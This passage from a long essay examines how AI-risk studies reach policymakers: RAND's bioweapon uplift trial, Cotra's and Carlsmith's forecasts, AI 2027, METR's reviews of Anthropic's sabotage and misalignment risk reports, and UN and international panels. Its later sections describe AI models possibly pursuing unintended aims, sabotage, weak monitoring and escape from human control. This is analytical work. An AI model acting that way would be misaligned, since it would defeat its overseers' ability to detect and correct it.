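Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could have detected a change of roughly one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But with this much variation between teams, even a true difference of one point would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

The study also lacked the comparison most relevant to policymakers' concerns, between novices with an LLM and novices with only the internet. Much of the concern was that a chatbot might give novices knowledge they lacked. Both inexperienced teams had an LLM. Their low scores show that it did not turn them into experts, but they might have scored even lower without it.

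Safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The experiment therefore tested the models with their restrictions in place, and Mouton and colleagues say they did not examine models without guardrails or models retrained for a specific purpose. A finding that a chatbot with guardrails gives little help could be a reason to keep the guardrails.

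Walsh (2024) made several of these points in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* less than two months after the results came out. He wrote that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. He also objected that RAND had not named the two models, which prevents anyone from repeating the test or judging which other models the result applies to. He thought RAND had overstated its conclusion, because an experiment on writing plans cannot settle whether LLMs raise the risk of an attack.

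Walsh raised similar doubts about an OpenAI study from the same winter, which found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance, and without it the results would have counted as significant. Both studies were weaker evidence of safety than their summaries suggested, though they seemed to confirm each other.

Walsh criticised a line circulated with the announcement, which overstated the findings by claiming that LLMs had not increased the danger of a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups. The report itself is more guarded, saying that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that nobody knows how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. RAND's publicity therefore went beyond its evidence in January, much as some headlines had in October.

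### Which version people used

RAND's January results were consistent with its October finding but reversed the emphasis. In October, RAND reported that LLMs could produce worrying text and said it did not yet know whether that mattered in practice. In January, it still reported the worrying text, but added that in a small experiment it had detected no improvement in planning by teams with an LLM. RAND bears some responsibility for the change in emphasis. By publishing examples before it had the comparison, it gave readers vivid evidence of danger three months before they could learn how much that evidence mattered.

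In April 2024, people on opposite sides of the regulation debate used different versions of the study. On 16 April, four U.S. senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed requiring developers to get a licence before releasing the most advanced models. They cited RAND, among other evidence, for the claim that some models "could produce outputs that could assist in the development of bioweapons". Their footnote cites the interim report, although the final one had been public for almost twelve weeks.

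The sentence is accurate, and the senators added that a dedicated person could find much of the information online. But they left out the only part of the study that tested whether the outputs helped. The footnote says the interim report was last accessed on 18 December 2023, before the final results existed. More than a dozen other footnotes give dates in February 2024, so the staff were still working on the references after the results came out and apparently did not return to this one. This looks like an oversight rather than a decision to hide the result.

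The citation is weak evidence that RAND's report influenced the senators. The report appears in one of 28 footnotes, and others cite the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and several congressional hearings. The senators would very probably have made the same proposal without it. The citation does show that legislators can keep using an early version of a report after its replacement appears.

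Two weeks later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed early regulation of AI, cited the final version. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) said the new report "essentially reverses the tone" of the first. That is a fair description of the tone, but ITIF also argued that experts had now concluded that LLMs did not significantly add to anyone's ability to carry out an attack, and argued that early rules would have been a mistake. It did not mention the sample size or RAND's warning about future models.

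No one seems to have systematically counted the press coverage of each version, so any comparison is rough. The Guardian, a national newspaper, covered the interim report, and smaller outlets repeated its story. RAND also promoted the final results, with a press announcement and a newsletter headed *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), but the surviving discussion of them is mostly in trade publications, think-tank commentary and specialist magazines. This fits the expectation that a warning reaches more people than its follow-up, but a few articles on each version aren't enough to establish it. The correction did reach people who could use it. ITIF built its argument on it about three months after the results came out, while the senators, who were arguing for a licence, cited the earlier version.

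### Uplift studies since 2024

RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so its result is almost no evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. In 2025 RAND published a paper with the opposite message. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Like the interim report of 2023, they rely on examples of what models can do, without a randomised comparison, but they draw a much firmer conclusion. The 2025 paper shows that RAND's researchers no longer regarded the 2024 finding as current, but it does not measure how much difference a model makes.

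Several trials have tried to measure that. Anthropic (2025) described an experiment much like RAND's in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Participants with the model averaged 63% on a planning task, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the finding was inconvenient for the company, which released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk.

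Two trials suggest that whether LLMs help novices depends on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory. It found no significant difference between those with LLMs, 5.2% of whom completed the core tasks, and those with only the internet, 6.6% of whom did.

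The laboratory trial's headline result is also incomplete on its own, because so few people in either group finished all the tasks that the main measure could hardly have revealed an effect. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. An official could accurately describe this trial either as finding no significant uplift or as leaving open the possibility that LLMs more than double a novice's chances.

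Together, these studies make it hard to argue that LLMs add nothing to what the internet provides, at least for planning and on-screen problems. The effect of LLMs on practical laboratory work is less certain, and the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026. The policy discussion has moved on to remedies. In August 2026, RAND published a report with nine strategies for reducing the danger of AI-enabled bioweapons, which it treats as potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

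### How often conclusions change before publication

A single study can't show how often a first version misleads its readers. The best figures come from biomedicine, where researchers can compare large numbers of preprints with the journal articles that followed. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for papers from the first months of Covid-19. It found that 17.2% of abstracts about the virus changed a main conclusion in some definite way before publication, compared with 7.2% of abstracts on other subjects. Most of these changes adjusted the strength or detail of a conclusion without overturning it.

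*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) found even more stability in a larger sample of 547 clinical preprints matched with their published versions. The numerical result for the main outcome differed in about a fifth of the pairs that reported one, but the overall interpretation was the same in 96.2%.

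These rates affect the earlier calculation about early release, which assumed that 15% of drafts lose their main claim. If the true share is 3.8% and a correction still misses 80% of readers, releasing early is better unless the harm of leaving one reader with a superseded claim is more than about 32 times the benefit of informing one reader a year early. At 15%, the threshold was about seven times.

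However, both comparisons include only preprints that a journal eventually published. Of the 1,399 preprints Janda and colleagues started with, 23% had still not appeared in a journal two years later. Some of those authors may have lost interest, but the unpublished preprints probably include a good share of the weakest work. If half of them had unsound main claims, and the 3.8% rate held for the rest, the overall failure rate would be about 14%, very close to the invented figure.

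It is also unclear how well this carries over to AI. Clinical researchers have established methods and reporting standards, and a drug does not change between the preprint and the article. But an AI risk report may describe a model that its developer replaces before a journal accepts the report, so its conclusion can be out of date even if reviewers found nothing to correct.

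## Reports reviewed by invited readers

Some of the best-known forecasts of danger from AI never went to a journal, but each had reviewers chosen by the authors or the organisations behind them. The value of this invited review depends on who the reviewers were, what they could see and whether anyone else could read their comments.

### A forecast posted as a draft

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, posted a long report on the web forum LessWrong. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) invited comments but asked readers not to share the report "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main graphs on Twitter. She explained that its conclusions were not yet the foundation's official view and that it might well contain errors. She had concentrated on the structure of the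 argument, so many of the numbers were provisional, and she had not yet dealt with all the comments received since July.

Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to guess how much computation the training would take. She divided her probability among several of these "anchors" and, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date was about 2050.

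That date was very uncertain. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the model's estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten billion trillion. A graph that peaks around mid-century shows very little of this uncertainty, so her request about sharing was sensible.

More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines*, counting articles that appeared on two forums. Less than a year after Cotra posted it, Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the foundation, published a summary of the method for general readers. One admirer wrote that all discussion of AI timelines should start from Cotra's framework, and compared it to the models that climate scientists use. The report ran to over 200 pages and was "still just a draft" when Epoch AI summarised it in June 2022. These readers were mostly researchers and forum members,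 so the links show attention within one community but not whether officials noticed the report.

Open Philanthropy did publish reviews, but slowly. David Roodman, an adviser to the foundation, wrote his in April 2020, five months before the draft went online. He mainly objected to how Cotra combined rival hypotheses. Open Philanthropy did not add his review to the public folder until September 2022, so forum readers debated the draft for two years without seeing his objection. A review by Jennifer Lin followed in November. By then Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative.

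Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who was not one of the invited readers, made the best-known attack on Cotra's report in December 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is almost no guide to how much an AI would need, because engineers and evolution solve problems so differently. Karnofsky replied within the month. More careful reviewing would not have settled the dispute, since Yudkowsky objected to the whole method rather than to how Cotra had carried it out.

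### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the same foundation, released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. He divided the risk into six steps, estimated each step's probability given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
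| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

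Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Open Philanthropy then solicited reviews, and in December 2021 he posted the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, along with his replies. The reviewers included several academic philosophers and people who worked on AI safety. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

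Invited review is most useful in cases like this, where an official could see that well-informed people had read the same 5% argument and reached very different estimates. A journal's referees would probably have had the same disagreement in private, and an editor would then have accepted or rejected the paper. Unfortunately, a briefing note has room for the 5% figure but not for a whole set of reviews.

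Soares also objected to the long chain of probabilities. People hesitate to put 95% or more on anything uncertain, so every extra step tends to pull the product down, even when the steps are closely related. Small changes to the inputs also change the result a lot. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, would have given 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points would have given 1.6%.

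In May 2022 Carlsmith added a bracketed sentence to the abstract saying that his estimate had gone up since the report came out and was now above 10%. He gave no reason there, so readers can't tell from that sentence whether the reviewers persuaded him. The abstract still includes the original figure. By May 2022, anyone who had noted down that figure in April 2021 had a number less than half his current estimate, and would have learned this only by checking the report again.

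Later critics have mostly attacked the report's premises, as the published reviewers had. The report contains few measurements, so there were few factual errors to catch. That makes it an easier case for invited review than a forecast that includes a computer model.

### AI 2027 and its hundred readers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story told month by month. An American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and the company must decide whether to keep going with a system it has reason to distrust. The story has two endings, one in which the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down, regains control and stays ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had written one of the published reviews of Carlsmith's report, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander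 rewrote the text to make it readable.

The team chose more than 100 people to comment before release, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and AI technology. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played the roles of governments and companies. It did not publish the readers' comments as a set, so outsiders can't check what the readers objected to or whether the team took their objections into account.

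A publicity campaign accompanied the release. The New York Times profiled the project the same day, and Kokotajlo and Alexander went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. By the AI Futures Project's own count, almost a million people visited the website and 166,000 watched the podcast interview within a few weeks. Team members also spoke at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, which is strong evidence that the report got attention. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and what would happen to Americans if it did not. Critics had worried about this kind of response, because readers could take the report either as the intended warning against racing or as a thriller in which America must beat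 China.

Vance did not need *AI 2027* to think of AI as a race. At a summit in Paris three months before he answered Douthat, he had dismissed hand-wringing about safety as a way to lose the AI future. His answer suggests that *AI 2027* failed to change how he framed the problem, but it does not show that the scenario led him to frame it as a race. No public record connects the scenario to a change in federal policy.

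Many early critics made the opposite objection to the China forecast. Some thought the authors underestimated the chance that China would catch up or take the lead, and Max Harms, in a generally friendly response, doubted that China would clearly fall behind. The authors promised a longer defence.

The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events they described, but their median was later. They explained that a market crash, a war over Taiwan or serious public unrest could each delay things, but that a most-likely story leaves out any event that is improbable on its own. For example, if each had a 30% chance and they were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one, so the most likely story would omit a delay that was more likely than not. A million visitors saw the year in the title, and presumably far fewer understood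 that the authors' median was later.

### The error in the timeline model

The most damaging criticism concerned a supplement that forecast when AI would write software better than the best human programmers. One of its two models extended a trend in AI systems' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Each doubling of the horizon had taken several months. The supplement gave substantial weight to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last.

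A commenter named Peter Johnson noticed that the starting point hardly matters if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. When the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. If today's best system is 20 doublings short of the target, it gets there in about 39.5 months. A system whose horizon is a billion times shorter needs about 30 more doublings, but gets there in about 44.8 months.

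| Starting point | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's system | 20 | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| A billion times worse | 50 | 225 months | 44.8 months |

On the curved trend, starting from a system a billion times worse delays superhuman AI by about five months. Johnson joked that one could start from a sloth with an abacus and still get superhuman AI in a few years.

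The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clearer how heavily its conclusions depended on it. But it defended the idea that progress might accelerate like this, and said nobody should apply the curve to an abacus, because the recent data would not support it in that case. It added that it had built this model late, as a simpler alternative to another that had influenced its views more. So many invited readers may have missed the problem because the model was built late, and because people who agree to comment on a story about the end of the world may not open the spreadsheet behind it.

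In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a much longer critique of both models. He found that the curved trend affected the preferred model too, and that a graph the team had used for publicity did not match the model it was supposed to illustrate. The team replied in detail, accepted some of his points and corrected the code. An unpaid outsider with time to read the code had improved this part of the forecast more than a hundred invited readers had. The team deserves some credit too for publishing the code he needed.

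Other objections were matters of judgement. Steve Newman, a software engineer, pointed out that the forecast compressed about a century of ordinary research into a year or so, with research going 250 times faster once AI is doing the work. That requires every part of the research to accelerate. If even 1% of the work can't go faster, the whole can never go more than 100 times faster. The forecasters endorsed researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that an AI better than the best humans at everything would leave no part of the work slow, although a shortage of computing power still might. They also offered to bet with sceptics, which gives critics a reason to be specific. One sceptic bet $100 that no AI would match the scenario's superhuman programmer by the end of 2028.

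At the end of 2025 the team replaced its models, and its forecast for the full automation of programming moved about three years later. The team attributed the change mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point, rather than to the errors titotal had found. AI progress in 2026 was then faster than most people had expected. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in his widely read newsletter that the scenario's predictions for 2026 had mostly come true (*AI #181*, 2026). The critics were still right about the model. A forecast can prove accurate for reasons that have little to do with its equations, and in April 2025 readers could judge this one only by its equations and the team's reputation.

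### A sequel about slowing down

In July 2026 the project published a new essay and gave the news site Axios the first look. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors, including Kokotajlo and his earlier co-author Thomas Larsen, want to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. They call for an agreement between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would then advance slowly, in view of one another. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to disclose everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

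*AI 2027* left the reader to draw the policy conclusion, whereas the sequel states it, which leaves much less room for the racing interpretation. In Pielke's terms, this is a move from describing possibilities towards issue advocacy. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

The Axios exclusive on the second essay quotes two of its authors and no outside expert. It mentions the gridlocked Congress and the tension with China as reasons the plan may fail politically, but no independent specialist explains whether the slowdown could be verified or why 2040 is the right year. Technical critics had responded to the first essay within weeks.

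### When the reviewer sees more than the public

AI companies have recently begun inviting outsiders to review their risk assessments. The most developed example involves Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's models then in use posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic had shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could judge what had been withheld from the public.

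The next rounds of review left a record of what they changed. In March 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revision it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. In May METR (2026) did the same for a section on AI that automates AI research. It had found that the original did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Readers could see the objection and the response more clearly than journals usually allow, but the first public version had gone out with an argument METR thought inadequate.

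Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of the risk from models like itself. Claude's review may catch some mistakes, but it can hardly count as independent.

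METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

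METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An ordinary referee, who sees little beyond the manuscript, could not have found this. Outside readers now know that the published evidence makes the monitoring look stronger than it is, but they don't know by how much or in what way, and they have to trust METR on this as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

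Anthropic chose the reviewer and could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company's comments led to small changes but altered none of their conclusions. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight because it rested entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The review's blunt wording shows that the veto did not make it tame in this case. That wording is weak evidence about the reviews a less tolerant company might allow, because the public would never see the ones that company blocked.

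Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on far more access and written under new terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether they affected the findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

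The lighter review was published in full, but large parts of the deeper one were withheld. This is probably hard to avoid, because a company that shows a reviewer more has more to keep from its competitors. In the companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public cannot fully check that disagreement, and it could matter a good deal to a regulator.

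Cotra, whose own draft had been public, addressed this problem in September 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about auditors before there is anything definite to audit. Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks the field will not learn what a good standard looks like if the evidence stays private and the verdict rests on a reviewer's judgement.

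It is hard to say what METR may have missed, since few outsiders can see the same material. One limit is that invited reviewers examine the subjects they are asked to examine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, while METR's reviews had dealt with sabotage, misalignment and automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board, could have requested an external review but had not.

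### A small circle of reviewers

Several people are connected to more than one of these reports. Kokotajlo reviewed Carlsmith and then wrote *AI 2027*. Karnofsky helped run the foundation that employed Cotra and Carlsmith, and in 2025 he co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma and colleagues at RAND thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts.

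*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is an ethnography of the overlapping communities concerned with effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. It describes them as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in front of decision-makers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study to claim that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking on AI.

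Trust lets forum members review drafts quickly. A member who has read Cotra for years can judge her new draft in an evening and will probably know which numbers to doubt. When the draft circulates outside the forum, it still has the reputation it gained there, but officials who read it don't know her work well enough to discount it as forum members would.

Members of a close community may also share blind spots. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual world, got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Prizes are one attempt to attract outside criticism. In September 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered large sums for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund collapsed with his exchange two months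 later, and Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. Both funders set the questions and prizes for challenges to their own views.

The evidence on blind spots is mixed. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed by a factor of millions, which does not look like groupthink. *AI 2027* fits the worry better, because over a hundred readers let through a fragile curve that people outside the project found. But Peter Johnson posted his objection on LessWrong as well as on Reddit, and titotal was a regular critic on the community's forums, so both took part in the community's discussions even though they were outside the invited group. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community produces and spreads its ideas. They did not set out to measure how often its claims are wrong, so their work can explain why a forecast got attention but not whether it deserved any.

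Defenders of invited review argue, with good reason, that it can be much more intensive than journal review. Journal referees seldom have the data or the code, whereas METR reviewed unredacted documents and then a revised text, and published an opinion on each. A journal would probably struggle to find a hundred referees for any paper. Carlsmith's public folder names his reviewers and includes his replies, which comes close to what the OMB requires for the most influential US government assessments.

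Even so, when no outside editor chooses the readers, an author can leave out a likely critic without telling anyone. RAND's forecasting report recommends adversarial testing, a stronger safeguard, for the models that shape expectations about AI. The testers would be institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict.

### Rules for checking claims

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of practice, partly in response to Ahmed and colleagues. He argues that if a close community relies on trust, it should have to document its claims so that outsiders can challenge them. His eight principles include publishing both failures and successes, listing known uncertainties, and getting independent verification of any central claim, which could involve an outside team repeating the work or looking for flaws in it.

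Navaie first examined how far current research falls short, using a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself, and nobody has yet independently verified his results. He says that the code is a proposal and that nobody has shown it improves research.

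Navaie's rules on secrecy are the most relevant to METR's reviews. Authors could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but a public log would record what kind of material they had withheld, who had approved this and when they would reconsider. METR's list of redacted evidence partly meets this standard, but Anthropic decided what to redact, while Navaie would give that decision to a named committee with at least one independent member. He would also choose some high-stakes claims by lottery for outside verification, so that authors could not steer the checkers towards their safest results. He suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts at refutation.

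A company that did all this alone would be at a disadvantage because its rivals would publish faster. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and regulators to impose the rules on everyone. That would work for researchers who need a grant or a publication, but it would have little effect on a nonprofit that can publish on its own website.

He also adjusts the requirements to how a claim is used. Exploratory work would need little more than clear labels on its conjectures, a short list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest. A claim used to justify a government decision would have to meet all eight principles. Cotra's draft, with its warnings and its request about graphs, would come close to meeting the lower standard. But authors don't control who uses their work, or when. *AI 2027* was a speculative story on a website in April 2025, and by late May the vice president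 was discussing it in an interview about national policy, though no reviewer had looked at it again.

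## International panels that publish before their work is complete

International expert panels have more control over who reads their reports and when, because they time publication to diplomatic meetings. Two such panels now assess AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group that writes the International AI Safety Report. He also co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

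| Text | Released | Meeting | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, interim version | 17 May 2024 | Seoul summit, from 21 May | 4 |
| Full version | 29 January 2025 | Paris summit, from 10 February | 12 |
| Two short "key updates" | 15 October and 25 November 2025 | None | |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi summit, from 16 February | 13 |
| UN panel, preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Geneva dialogue, from 6 July | 5 |
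| UN panel, brief on loss of control | 21 September 2026 | Security Council meeting, 23 September | 2 |

Delegates can read a summary before the meeting opens, but a specialist who finds a serious mistake has little chance of publishing the finding by then, let alone of getting the panel to respond.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists 16 writers, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. They included Casper and Bommasani, who later disagreed in print about how much evidence AI policy needs. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN helped decide the scope and then commented on the full draft. Some advisers were academics, but others, including an official from the US Department of Commerce and the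 UK government's chief scientific adviser, worked for governments that would read the report. The UK also ran the secretariat from its AI Safety Institute.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the UK had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the full version, goes further, stating that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. That can't be literally true, because the same page says that Bengio and the writers considered all the feedback they received and used it where needed. Governments could comment on the text but not veto any of it, and Bengio had the last word. This was invited review, and the report's intended readers supplied many of the reviewers.

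Letting officials comment on a draft has a clear advantage, because they learn its weak points and will find it harder to dismiss the published report. Governments also had the findings well before the public did, so a summit text could reflect the report even if negotiators had finished the text by the report's release date. Advisers who lost an argument could record their dissent publicly only on a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the interim report.

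### From the interim version to the full one

The full report came out eight months after the interim one, and it states in many sections what had changed in between.

| Subject | Interim version, May 2024 | Full version, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current AI systems help attackers more than the internet does | In some tests, a model planned better than experts who had the internet; one company raised its own risk rating from low to medium |
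| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Models could find and exploit some weaknesses on their own |
| Loss of control | Broad agreement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and disagreement about future ones | The same |

The first two rows changed because companies released better models in the second half of 2024, not because anyone had found a mistake in the interim version. A journal that accepted that version in May would have printed the same reassuring sentences and left them unchanged. The interim version was calmer than the later one, so an official who relied on it would have underestimated the risk. People who worry about early release usually picture the reverse, an alarming draft followed by a calmer final text, as with RAND's biology study.

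The wording on loss of control hardly changed, because the disagreement was about the future and eight months of new evidence could not settle it. The full report described some experts as considering it implausible, some as considering it likely, and others as seeing "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity", as quoted in *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a Guardian article.

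Bengio presented the full report at the Paris summit, but the governments there largely set their own priorities. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its priorities included access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use. Its short passage on safety praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary promises companies had made there, but the statement did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The United States and the UK refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement said too little about national security. The French hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name.

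The report had the attention of dozens of governments, an official place on the summit programme and twelve days to influence the signatories, but they still chose a different frame. That could be because the report made no recommendations for a summit to adopt, though a government that accepted its account of the dangers would probably have wanted at least a sentence about them.

By late 2025 Bengio's team had decided that a yearly report was too slow, so it issued two key updates, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, without waiting for a summit. The first update reported that developers had released new models with stronger safeguards as a precaution, in case the models could help people develop biological weapons. Seventeen months earlier, the series had reported no strong evidence of such a problem.

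At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio named the rise of AI agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These systems carry out tasks on their own for long periods, often with access to passwords and the internet, so people have fewer chances to notice problems.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

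The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly set it up by consensus, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and its job is to assess the evidence without prescribing policy. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report four months later. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, which describes the text as a starting point for the Geneva dialogue.

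Besides Bengio, at least three panel members had worked on the 2024 interim report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir as a senior adviser and Balaraman Ravindran as India's representative. The panel also adopted the phrase "evidence dilemma", though hardly independently, since Bengio was in charge of both reports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in a disclaimer that its report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. It also promised to update the report through the year. These terms are reasonable for a document that 40 people in different time zones wrote in four months, but the haste shows in places. The executive summary claims that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the economics chapter gives roughly 60% for the United States since 1940. The summary also says that automated chemistry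 laboratories discover materials more than ten times faster, but the science chapter claims only that they produce data more than ten times faster, which does not necessarily mean ten times as many discoveries.

Neither slip affects the main argument, and a careful reviewer would probably have caught both. But they are in the summary, which is the part most people read. The panel released the summary in all six official UN languages and the full report only in English and French, so a delegate who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could not have checked the summary against the report.

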